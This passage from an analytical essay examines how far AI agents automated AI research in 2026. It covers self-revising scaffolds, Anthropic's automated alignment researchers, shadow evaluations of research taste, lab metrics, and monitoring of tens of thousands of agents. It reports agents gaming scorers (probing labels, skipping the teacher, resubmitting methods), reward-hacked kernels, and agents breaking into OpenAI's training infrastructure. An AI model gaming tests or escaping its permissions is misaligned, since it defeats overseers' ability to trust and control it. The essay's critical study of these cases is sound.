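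Even this slowdown could come partly from the tests. On the weather task, AIDE₄₇ and AIDE₈₅ found the same family of changes in every run, so there may have been little left to find. To learn whether self-improvement was slowing or the tests had little room left for gains, a team would have to move the agents to harder tasks and see whether progress resumed.

### Loops that also change the weights

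Freezing the model keeps these experiments affordable, but it probably limits how much the agents can improve. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) argue in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* that a self-revising agent faces diminishing returns while the set of changes it can reach stays fixed. Rewriting the scaffold can widen that set for a while, for example by adding a tool that makes new kinds of edits possible, but they expect improvement to reach a limit eventually if the model stays frozen. Choosing the best answer from several agents gets to that limit sooner but doesn't raise it.

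Some teams have therefore started to update the weights as well. *SIA* (2026) combines weight updates with scaffold edits. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) retrains models over several generations. Copies of one model work as a group, and often each copy has only some of the facts needed for the answer. The next generation trains mainly on messages that passed an automatic check, such as whether a message includes all the facts its writer has. The method needs no stronger teacher model and no answer key.

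For four to six generations, each generation beat its predecessor on unseen problems from PlanBench (a planning test), HiddenBench (where facts are split among the agents) and the cooperative card game Hanabi. In a control on another split-facts test, a second-generation model with 9 billion parameters beat a model trained on the original model's messages. The first generation had apparently produced better training material than the original. This is a small example of compounding, in which a better system makes a better successor.

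The unbroken series of gains is less surprising because the team releases a generation only after it beats its predecessor on fresh tasks. This rule protects against luck, but it also means that every released generation is an improvement by design. Six successes in a row could therefore be six shrinking gains or six growing ones. The models are also small by frontier standards, at up to 27 billion parameters. People designed the training method, and learning to pass facts around a group is a long way from learning to design a better one.

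### Gamed tests and frontier training

A system that edits itself thousands of times has many chances to exploit its tests. In the DGM's experiments on SWE-bench, the model that suggested improvements could see the benchmark's private tests, though the coding agent could not see them during evaluation. Zhang, Hu and colleagues checked the logs and edits by hand and saw no hard-coded solutions. They also note that SWE-bench was probably in the training data of the underlying models.

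Weco directly measured reward hacking, which is raising the score without doing the intended job, by having its agents speed up kernels. It counted a kernel as a hack if most of the measured speedup disappeared in a real training loop or the kernel crashed there. The rate fell from 55% for AIDE₀ to 32% for AIDE₈₅, although nobody had selected for a lower rate. That is encouraging, but the test had only 38 cases, and the gap between AIDE₈₅ and AIDE-human, whose rate was 39%, is about three cases.

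AIDE₈₅ also contained a patch for a scoring script that wrongly failed a whole task whenever a single case failed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the agent repaired the fault rather than exploiting it, but some of the rise in its private grade may come from that repair and not from better research. The patch also shows that the agent's code could affect how the agent was graded.

The evidence on transfer to other models is also mixed. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the model used during the search, the DGM's best SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, with the same replacement model, the score rose only from 35.6% to 36.8%. On ALE-Bench, a better scaffold made more difference than a better model. AIDE₈₅ with the cheap Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858, while AIDE₀ with Anthropic's much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1796 at the same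 $20 budget per run. But on MLE-Bench, AIDE₈₅ gave Fable 5 no measurable gain.

Frontier training is harder to improve this way because each test would cost much more. Evaluating one DGM agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs about $350, and the search needed dozens of these evaluations. An agent that rewrote a model's training method would need a training run for each test. These runs are cheap with small models, as in autoresearch, but the gains may not carry over to large ones. Zhang, Hu and colleagues left retraining the underlying model to future work, partly because of the computing it would need.

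## Can AI agents carry out AI research from question to result?

Agents that rewrite a scaffold do only part of a researcher's work. Researchers also form hypotheses, design experiments that could disprove them, and decide what the results mean. In 2026 several teams gave agents whole research projects that lasted days. The agents did very well on projects that came with a score to raise, but much worse on those without one.

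### Nine agents and a scored problem

Anthropic published the best-known of these experiments in April 2026. The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a capable model when the only teacher is a less capable one. Alignment researchers care about this because people may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. The weak model stands in for the people.

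*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) used two small open models, a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The teacher labeled the training examples, sometimes wrongly, and the student had to learn from those labels. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred.

The score has a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the teacher's own accuracy, and the ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. The "performance gap recovered", or PGR, is the share of the distance between them that a method covers:

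PGR = (student's accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels would be right 80% of the time. A student that reaches 70% with only the teacher's labels has a PGR of 0.5. A PGR of 0.97 therefore means that the student is almost as accurate as one trained on correct labels, not that it is 97% accurate.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Then nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 took over. Each had its own workspace and access to a shared forum, a shared code store and a server that calculated the PGR for any set of predictions. The agents proposed hypotheses, trained models, read one another's findings and decided what to try next. After five days and 800 agent-hours, which cost about $18,000, they had reached a PGR of 0.97.

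The agents devised training methods as well as adjusting settings. One method, with a PGR of 0.75, checked how well each of the teacher's labels fitted the way the student model internally groups similar examples, then trained only on the half that fitted best. When an idea rested on an untested assumption, the agents tended to run a small experiment first and start full training only if the assumption held. Their results got worse when the team made them follow a fixed sequence of steps.

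The agents scored 97% and the two humans 23%, but the conditions favored the agents. Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in about 110 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. The humans tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones and could start from the humans' code. The agents could also submit predictions without limit, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this fitting and recommend checking such methods on entirely new data.

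### What people supplied and what carried over

According to Anthropic, the only meaningful role people played was setting direction, but this included choosing the problem, building the datasets, defining the score, and writing the baseline code. People also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that without those directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and reached a PGR of almost three times the human baseline, instead of more than four times. The article calls the problem "unusually well-suited to automation" because it has a single objective measure of success.

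People also had to catch the cheating. On a set of math problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and stopped using the teacher. On a coding task, agents ran the code to check whether it worked, although they were supposed to learn from the teacher's judgments. Some agents changed one prediction at a time and watched whether the PGR rose, which revealed the correct label. The researchers had not predicted any of this and disqualified the cheating they found, but patching the environment mostly led the agents to new tricks.

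The team then tried the agents' two best methods on other kinds of data. The top method reached a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, still about double the human baseline. The second reached 0.75 on math but made performance on code worse.

The test that matters most for AI development was on a production model, because a discovery can speed up the next generation of models only if it works on the models a lab builds. Anthropic applied one of the agents' methods to Claude Sonnet 4 using its own training infrastructure, and the gain was half a percentage point, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues give its PGR as 0.78, so it may not have been the best available. Wen and colleagues suspect that their simple way of reading the model's preferences was at fault, which may be right, since they tried only one idea.

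### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

An August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), dealt with several of these weaknesses. The researchers gave agents ten kinds of bad behavior to reduce, one at a time, including deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief). An earlier version of the paper had the broader title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

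Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. The score was based on how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed. It combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the results together, so a method scored zero if there was even one benchmark it didn't improve.

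The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's math, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. A second AI checked each method's code for forbidden shortcuts before it ran. For each failure, the team also withheld one benchmark from the agents.

Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, which makes this experiment better evidence of general methods than the April one. The team found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of those, the agent had resubmitted an old method to try to get a higher score by chance.

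For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours per idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct contest, mainly because the humans couldn't revise their proposals after the team implemented them, while the agents saw their scores and tried again. For each failure, the reported agent result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, compared with about four human ideas. If all 154 ideas were independent and equally likely to score highest, the agents would still win on a given failure 97% of the time, and on all seven more than 80% of the time. The agents' methods were not independent, since later ones built on earlier ones, but winning on all seven is still very weak evidence about whether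 a typical agent idea is better than a typical human one.

The agents' lead over human researchers also depends on whether average or best results are compared. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across runs, while six researchers' proposals averaged 20%. But Anthropic reports that the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

Cost may be the fairer comparison. At the roughly $4 per agent-hour that Chen and colleagues report, five agents working for 48 hours use about $960 of model time, not counting the GPUs. Eight hours of a human researcher's time costs $1,200 at the study's rate of $150 an hour. For about the price of one human proposal, a lab gets a long search through many methods, which people can then refine.

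The team also tested whether the agents needed human direction. Agents did about equally well in 30 runs that began with one of the human ideas and 30 in which they chose their own direction. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either, although varied directions had helped a great deal in April. The later agents used a newer model and began with a survey of the literature, either of which might explain the difference. The survey was full of human ideas, and the agents relied on it heavily. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods were variations on one published technique.

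The last part of the study comes closest to one AI building another. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve the behavior of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 could only create training data, not change the training method. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

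This is an impressive result on a production-grade model, the kind on which the April method had failed. However, Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same automated audit used in the final comparison, and Anthropic's training has to cover far more than ten failures. The work improved Opus 4.8's behavior, not its capabilities, so it gives no reason to expect Opus 4.8 to be better at building its successor.

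### Open questions without a score

Much of AI research has no score to optimize. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) introduced the "shadow evaluation" to test agents on this kind of work. They gave an agent the central question of a good unpublished paper, then had the paper's authors review the result as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question.

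The team did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The question in the first was whether a language model's personality can be split into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The goal of the second was an alarm that sounds when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate because the data have changed. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model time, and additional credit for GPUs.

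The agents did all the engineering. They rented and repaired GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments, and produced complete papers. People fixed one bug in the scaffold, extended the deadline by a day, and asked for clearer writing. The agents did better than most of the team's collaborators had expected. Nine of the eleven surveyed before the experiment had predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve.

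The reviewers nonetheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. In the personality paper, the agent seemed to have picked its five traits by hand, and its method of measuring them was possibly circular. It trained a model on, say, cheerful text and then counted cheerful words to see whether the model had become more cheerful. The paper's results showed no advantage over an existing way of controlling personality, so the reviewer couldn't see what problem the work solved.

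In the other paper, the agent tested a few signals inside the model, found that none made a good alarm, and concluded that no such signal could work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, agreed from his own experience that the signals the agent had tried don't work, but he called the general conclusion "a huge leap". The alarm the agent recommended instead was similar to published methods, and it did much worse on real changes in the data than on artificial ones.

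Both agents started well, with hypotheses that resembled the authors' own early ideas, but dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent ruled out all six of its approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left before the original deadline, and spent the rest of its time defending a negative result.

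The problem persisted even though the agents could send drafts to an AI reviewer for criticism. In about fifteen rounds, the reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither agent started over, although a person with half the budget left and repeated rejections might have.

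The evidence is limited to two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some members of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The agents had no option to report that they had failed, which may have pushed them toward writing up negative results. A repeat of the second project with GPT‑5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold produced many of the same failures, so the original model and scaffold probably don't fully explain them. The team could not test Anthropic's stronger Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI R&D.

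A much larger experiment found a similar weakness. From August to November 2026, 936 agents in 35 labs each produced a study, mostly in AI research, on broad themes that people had chosen. Reviewers graded the studies blind against recent human papers. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* reports that the agents' papers scored higher for rigor and clarity, but only 20% introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of the human papers.

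The higher score for rigor warrants some caution, because a paper can look rigorous and be wrong. Kiến Thức's *Gần 1.000 AI cùng nghiên cứu khoa học, kết quả bất ngờ*, a secondhand account, reports that checks that included running the code reversed the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases. Those cases had already drawn serious criticism, so the rate among all 936 studies could be much lower.

### Can a model pick a better next step?

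Anthropic has tried to measure research judgment more directly. Its staff reviewed real sessions from early 2026 in which a researcher and Claude investigated an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. They found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour. For each one, they showed various Claude models the session up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether each model's suggestion was better than what the researcher had done.

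Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview won 64%. Both models were tested on the same 129 moments, so this is some evidence that newer models make better suggestions, but the 13-point rise is only about twice the standard error if the two results are treated as independent.

Anthropic chose the moments behind the 64% figure because the human had gone wrong, so an ordinary sensible suggestion had a good chance of winning. The figure therefore doesn't mean that the model has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. On 127 other moments where the human had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. This lower rate also suggests that the judge wasn't simply favoring Claude's answers, because it would have done so in both sets.

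Neither percentage describes a typical day's work, which is some mixture of good and bad decisions. Let *q* be the share of moments at which the human goes astray, and suppose the two sets represent all the moments there are. The model's overall rate of winning would then be

0.64*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*)

Mythos Preview would win half the comparisons only if *q*, the share of moments at which researchers went astray, were about 0.68. A model that has a better idea nearly two times in three when a researcher is wrong is still worth consulting, but someone has to know when the researcher is wrong. Anthropic knew because it could look back at how each session had turned out.

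### The dispute over research taste

Researchers call this kind of judgment "taste", meaning a sense of which problems matter, which ideas will probably work and when to give up. They disagree about whether models have it, partly because different tests measure different things.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures a model's taste, meaning how well it chooses experiments once someone has given it a problem. The same coding agent runs the experiments for every model, so being better at programming gives a model no advantage. A model that matches a human expert's score with half the compute counts as twice as efficient. The best models' efficiency doubled every 14 months from 2023 to December 2025, and has doubled about every three months since then (95% confidence interval: 1.7 to 5 months). This is fast progress on an important part of research, because better experiments let a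 lab get more from the same chips.

Results are weaker in tests that leave more of the choice to the model. In *rTaste* (2026), agents proposed five small experiments and picked one, and the researchers found no evidence that the pick was better than the first experiment the agent wrote down. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI proposals with the research that people went on to publish. The models matched those ideas at only about 18% of the human level.

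In blind reviews by experts, the proposals that no human paper shared did worst, which suggests that the low match does not come from models seeing opportunities that people had missed. The models often found the right topics and methods but failed to turn them into a promising plan. Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed in roughly the same way.

Wen and colleagues ask whether research needs taste or just a wide variety of attempts, and point out that an elegant idea can lose to a simple one in practice. If agents can run hundreds of cheap experiments, they may find what a researcher with excellent taste would have found.

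Testing many methods works when each attempt takes little time and compute and the score is reliable. Chen and colleagues could test hundreds of methods because each took half an hour on one GPU. They note that some failures may appear only when a model works for days, and testing for those would allow far fewer attempts. As training runs get longer and more expensive, it becomes more valuable to choose the right methods to test.

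Running many attempts also produces many results to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated alignment research could produce a convincing case that a model is safe, with errors in it that neither people nor agents notice. The April agents exploited flaws in a scoring system that researchers had tried hard to protect. Nothing would automatically flag an equivalent mistake on a question without a score.

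### If most progress is incremental

By late 2026, agents had taken well-specified problems from hypothesis to result and sometimes outperformed the people they were compared with. No public experiment had shown an agent choosing an important problem on its own or reliably identifying which of its results were trustworthy. OpenAI says it has an automated "research intern" but also that its agents still have difficulty with research judgment and with producing reliable results, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

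Anthropic accepts that people are still better at choosing problems, but argues that this may matter less than it seems. It says that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which Anthropic says Claude already does well. If people do only the small part of the work that sets direction and Claude does the rest, each person can direct far more research. Anthropic adds that choosing problems well may be another ability that models lack at first and later acquire.

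I find the first half of this argument fairly convincing. Training loss, code speed and benchmark results are all scores, and a lab can make a lot of progress by improving them.

But Kirgis and colleagues' reviewers rejected papers because the agents used weak tests, chose unrepresentative data and drew overly broad conclusions, not because the papers lacked a breakthrough on the scale of the transformer. Incremental research also takes the judgment to avoid such mistakes, for example when deciding whether a small gain is real before a lab builds it into an expensive training run.

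How much this limits AI development depends on how much of a frontier lab's work resembles the April experiment and how much resembles the two unpublished papers. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know the proportion.

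## How much of their own work do the labs say AI does?

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all published figures for how much of their work AI does. The figures are hard to interpret because each company counts something different. One is a share of lines of code, another compares the hours worked by agents and by people, and a third depends on Claude's ratings of work that Claude helped to do.

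### Lines of code

The best-known figure is the share of Anthropic's merged lines of code that Claude writes. Merged lines are those added to the shared code behind the company's products and systems. Anthropic put the share at more than 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before it released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

The 80% figure is a fairly careful count. Anthropic's leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more, but their estimates included scripts and experimental code, which the 80% leaves out. The 80% may also be a little low, because Anthropic's attribution system misses some of Claude's lines, and the lines it doesn't credit to Claude include code that other software generated automatically.

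In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

The two figures together don't show that Claude has taken over 80% of what engineers used to do. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024, nearly all of them typed by hand, and now merges 800, of which Claude wrote 640. The other 160 lines are more than the engineer's whole daily output in 2024. Some of the 160 are automatic or wrongly attributed, and Anthropic says its engineers increasingly direct and review code instead of typing it. But the figures would also fit an engineer who types as much as ever while Claude writes a great deal of additional code.

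Anthropic published newer figures in October, in the prospectus for its stock market listing. According to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. From July through September, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

Companies can be liable for misleading statements in a prospectus, so these numbers deserve somewhat more trust than those in a blog post, but they are also vaguer. Infobae points out that Anthropic doesn't define a "contribution", which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. Anthropic also doesn't report how much of the generated code reaches production without people reworking it. It warns investors that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics. It also has a commercial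 interest in reporting a high number because it sells Claude Code.

The jump from eight times to 45 times in one quarter is hard to take at face value. Some of it is probably real, because Anthropic finished training stronger internal models during those months, according to The Indian Express. But the June figure describes the typical engineer and the October figure is an average, which a few very heavy users can raise far above the median. If nine out of ten engineers merged eight times the 2024 amount and the tenth used many agents to merge 378 times the 2024 amount, the median would still be eight and the average would be 45.

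Staff also disagree about quality. Many at Anthropic believe Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and had roughly caught up by the middle of 2026. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it can merge. When Anthropic ran the reviewer on old changes, it found about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Some very good engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviewer is useful even though it didn't find the rest.

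Google says AI generates 75% of its new code, up from an earlier 50%. That total includes code for Search, Maps and many other products that have little to do with training Gemini. The 75% is good evidence that AI coding has become routine at a very large company, but it is a poor measure of how much AI contributes to AI R&D.

### Sessions that succeed

Anthropic also tracks how often Claude Code sessions succeed, because a model can write a lot of code without finishing the job. Another copy of Claude judges each session and counts it as a success only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, where even the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate rose from about 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026.

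The rule against corrections makes a 76% success rate hard to reach. But staff chose which jobs to give Claude, and as they learn which ones are worth handing over, the success rate could rise even if the model stayed the same. Harder requests could lower it, and Anthropic notes that changes in workload cause short-term swings.

Another weakness is that a model judges the sessions, and its rating may not reflect a bug that turns up a month later. Anthropic also reports that staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often for a year. This makes the upward trend in the success rate more believable, but it isn't an independent check, because the rate already depends on corrections.

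OpenAI uses an AI classifier for a similar purpose. It sorts researchers' requests by how long a person would need to complete them, then estimates how often agents succeed. The estimated success rates generally rose from January to July 2026. OpenAI also reports that humans intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the 4-to-8-hour range.

OpenAI counts those tasks as successes, but Anthropic would count many of them as failures. If agents attempted 100 tasks of this length and completed 60, 33 of them with a correction along the way, the success rate would be 60% by OpenAI's rule and 27% by Anthropic's.

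OpenAI also leaves out tasks whose outcome the classifier can't determine. This is reasonable, but it probably removes a good deal of research, because it is much harder to tell whether an explanation for a strange result is correct than whether a crashed job runs again. The two shadow-evaluation papers would have been difficult for such a classifier, since it took experts to find their flaws.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

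Code and sessions cover only part of building a model. Anthropic's broader *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers how much of AI R&D is done by AI, how well people and software oversee the agents, and where the company's computing power goes.

For the first of these, Anthropic built a prototype called the R&D Automation Index. Anthropic used it to rate work on Epoch's scale from AL0 to AL5, based on internal work records such as Slack messages and other documents, and Claude did much of the rating.

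Anthropic put 26% of its AI R&D at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. At AL4, Claude leads the work and a person supervises. Mint reports that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above.

The 90% includes the 26%, so in August at least 64% of the work at Anthropic was at AL3, where Claude does large parts of a task under close human direction. A quarter of the work had moved to looser supervision within six months, which is very fast if the ratings are sound.

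Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* lists two reasons for caution about the ratings that Anthropic acknowledges, the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work. Claude may rate its own work too generously. It may also lack the information to tell AL3 from AL4, which differ in how closely a person directed the work. If a researcher corrected the agent in conversation and the written record holds only the request and the finished result, the work will look more independent than it was.

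The records cover some kinds of work better than others. Agents leave long logs, and teams discuss engineering problems on Slack, but a researcher who drops a bad idea before writing it down leaves no record of the decision. Deciding what not to do is a large part of research judgment, and an index built from documents is likely to miss much of it.

The share also depends on how much each piece of work counts. Say a team finishes ten jobs in a 40-hour week. Nine take an hour each and the tenth takes 31 hours. If AI leads the nine short jobs, it leads 90% of the jobs, but those jobs take up only 22.5% of the hours.

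AI's share can also rise because the total amount of work grows. Suppose people handled 100 jobs in February and handle the same 100 in August, while agents lead 35 new ones that nobody would have bothered with before. In a simple count, AI leads 35 of the 135 jobs, or 26%, although it has taken over none of the work people were doing. Anthropic says Claude does work of this kind, such as long-postponed cleanup. Giving each type of work a fixed weight would remove much of this effect.

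Finally, a scale with steps can make gradual change look sudden. If Claude's share of the work on many similar tasks rose from just under half to just over half, they could all move from "collaborates" to "leads" at about the same time. The rise from under 1% to 26% is strong evidence that Anthropic's staff delegate more than before, but it doesn't mean Claude became 26 times as capable or as useful.

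### What supervision means with 30,000 agents

In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The company had 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to Infobae, so nearly six agents were running for every employee, counting staff in sales and finance.

People can't watch that many agents step by step. Anthropic's monitoring systems analyzed more than a billion agent decisions in August, or roughly 9,000 per employee per working day. An automated monitor checks each action before it happens, and it blocked about one in 47,000. A second system checks the records afterward and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review. About 50 of the most serious cases go to a person each week.

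At AL4, "a human supervises" must therefore mean mostly that a person sets the task and approves the result, while software does nearly all the checking in between. This bears on whether AI is a tool in human hands, because a lab could stay at AL4 on paper while its staff understood less and less of how the work was done. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

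### OpenAI's research intern

The "automated research intern" that OpenAI announced on September 6 has to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a person days.

That definition is easier to meet than it sounds because it doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much help it may have. METR's time horizons always come with a success rate. Under OpenAI's definition, an agent that completes a three-day task one time in four, after several corrections, could arguably qualify. Human interns also need help, so the interventions don't disprove the claim. But OpenAI chose the definition, made the measurements and decided that it had met the goal.

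According to the announcement, the research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor in mid-August. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so an agent that spends eight hours making no progress adds as much to the total as one that finds an important bug. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, notes that the figure could easily suggest three additional researchers for each person.

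Agents can also run day and night. A single agent running all week would log 168 hours, or 21 eight-hour workdays, while its user worked five, a ratio of 4.2 to 1. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 therefore equals less than one agent running continuously per researcher, assuming researchers work a normal five-day week. The growth is more impressive than the level, since agents' total running time was still below humans' total working time before June.

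Individual use varies widely around the average. OpenAI ranked the members of its research organization by how much they used agents. At the prices outside developers pay, the median member used more than $600 a day of inference (the computing needed to run a finished model), and the member at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. The top tenth alone therefore adds at least $700 a day to the organization's average. A few people with many agents may account for much of the 3.1.

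Anthropic has also published a dollar figure for its own use of Claude. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that this use, valued at customer prices, first exceeded the company's monthly spending on staff, excluding stock awards, in April 2026. The value rose more than 250-fold between January and September, roughly doubling each month.

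Dollar figures like these measure the input to the work, not its output. They also depend on prices, so a lab that switched to a model costing twice as much per word would double its figure without doing any more work. The list price differs from what the computing costs the lab.

OpenAI's breakdown of its agents' work is more informative about the kind of help they give. The company sorted everything the agents wrote into Epoch's categories of AI R&D and counted the tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) in each. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January. By August all categories had grown, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share.

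However, a small share of tokens is weak evidence that agents contribute little to planning, because even an important plan can be short. A plan for a month of experiments may fit on one page, while the code for it runs to thousands of lines. The better evidence that people do the planning is OpenAI's direct statement that people set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide what to scale up.

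Some of the most convincing evidence is that OpenAI's staff now ask each other for help less often. Several teams held office hours to help researchers with faulty experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main internal help channel also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that picked up the traffic. This evidence doesn't rely on an AI judge, and the staff had no reason to make the agents look good. It shows agents replacing one kind of human help, though OpenAI doesn't estimate how many hours this saves.

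The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, in data going back to January 2025. OpenAI says the increase is correlated with the use of its coding agent, but points out that it had much more computing power by then.

August was an unusual month, so the snapshot might look different in a normal one. After agents broke into OpenAI's research infrastructure in July, the company shut down and then restricted the service it used for training, and paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. Researchers shifted computing power to other models, and some of the agents' work in those weeks may have gone into security.

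### The figures side by side

| Figure | What it counts | Compared with what | Who or what judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026: over 80% | Lines of code attributed to Claude | All merged lines | Attribution software |
| Anthropic, second quarter 2026: 8 times | Code merged per day by the typical engineer | The same in 2024 | Company records |
| Anthropic, September 2026: over 90% | Contributions by Claude, unit undefined | All contributions to the code | Company records |
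| Anthropic, third quarter 2026: over 45 times | Average code contributed per engineer per day | The same in 2024 | Company records |
| Anthropic, May 2026: 76% | Clear successes without correction | Claude Code sessions on the most open-ended tasks | Claude |
| Anthropic, August 2026: 26% | Work that Claude leads (AL4) | AI R&D work in the index | Largely Claude |
| OpenAI, mid-August 2026: 3.1 | Agent running time, in eight-hour days | Human workdays in the research organization | Usage records |
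| OpenAI, mid-August 2026: over $600 a day | Agent use at customer prices | The middle person in the research organization | Usage records |
| OpenAI, six months to about August 2026: over half | Successes with at least one human intervention | Successful tasks of 4 to 8 human hours | An AI classifier |
| Google, 2026: 75% | AI-generated code | New code across the company | Google |

A single job can score very differently on these measures. Suppose a researcher would need six hours to work out alone why a test run has slowed down. Instead, she runs four agents for three hours each in one session, and spends two hours closely directing them and checking their findings. At one point she has to stop them from investigating the wrong cause. She then merges 1,000 lines of new code, 950 of them written by the agents.

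The AI's share of the code is 95%. The agents ran for 12 hours and she worked for two, a ratio of six to one. OpenAI would record a success with an intervention, while Anthropic's session judge would record no success, because the agents needed correcting. The job is at AL3 on Epoch's scale, so it doesn't count toward the share of work that Claude leads. The job took two hours of her time instead of six, but none of these measures reflects that saving.

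Converting one measure into another doesn't work well either. If Anthropic's 30,000 agents ran around the clock, they would log 630,000 eight-hour days a week, while 5,300 employees working five days a week would log about 26,500. That ratio of 24 to 1 is nearly eight times OpenAI's. But the calculation can't show which company gets more work out of AI, because Anthropic's count may include many agents that are waiting for something, and OpenAI compares its agents only with its research organization.

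Adding or multiplying the figures is worse. If coding takes 60% of a project's time and Claude writes 90% of the lines, Claude does not necessarily do 54% of the project, because some lines take much longer to produce than others. Ten lines that fix a subtle error can take longer than the other thousand, and someone still has to review them all.

Each measure is more useful when a company repeats it in the same way, because a constant bias distorts a trend less than it distorts a single figure. Anthropic plans to publish its index regularly, and wants evaluators from several outside organizations to work inside the company and monitor such metrics. The public would still have to rely on what those evaluators can report. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate study of the company's pace, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence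 that METR had found most informative.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the details could help other developers go faster. He promised Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

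## Why do more code and faster tasks not mean equally faster progress?

Saving a researcher an hour doesn't bring the next model an hour closer. The researcher may spend the hour on something less useful, the extra code may wait for a reviewer, and the extra experiment may wait for chips. Some of the gain usually disappears at each step. The size of the original gain is also hard to know, because people judge their own speed badly.

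### The trial that became too hard to run

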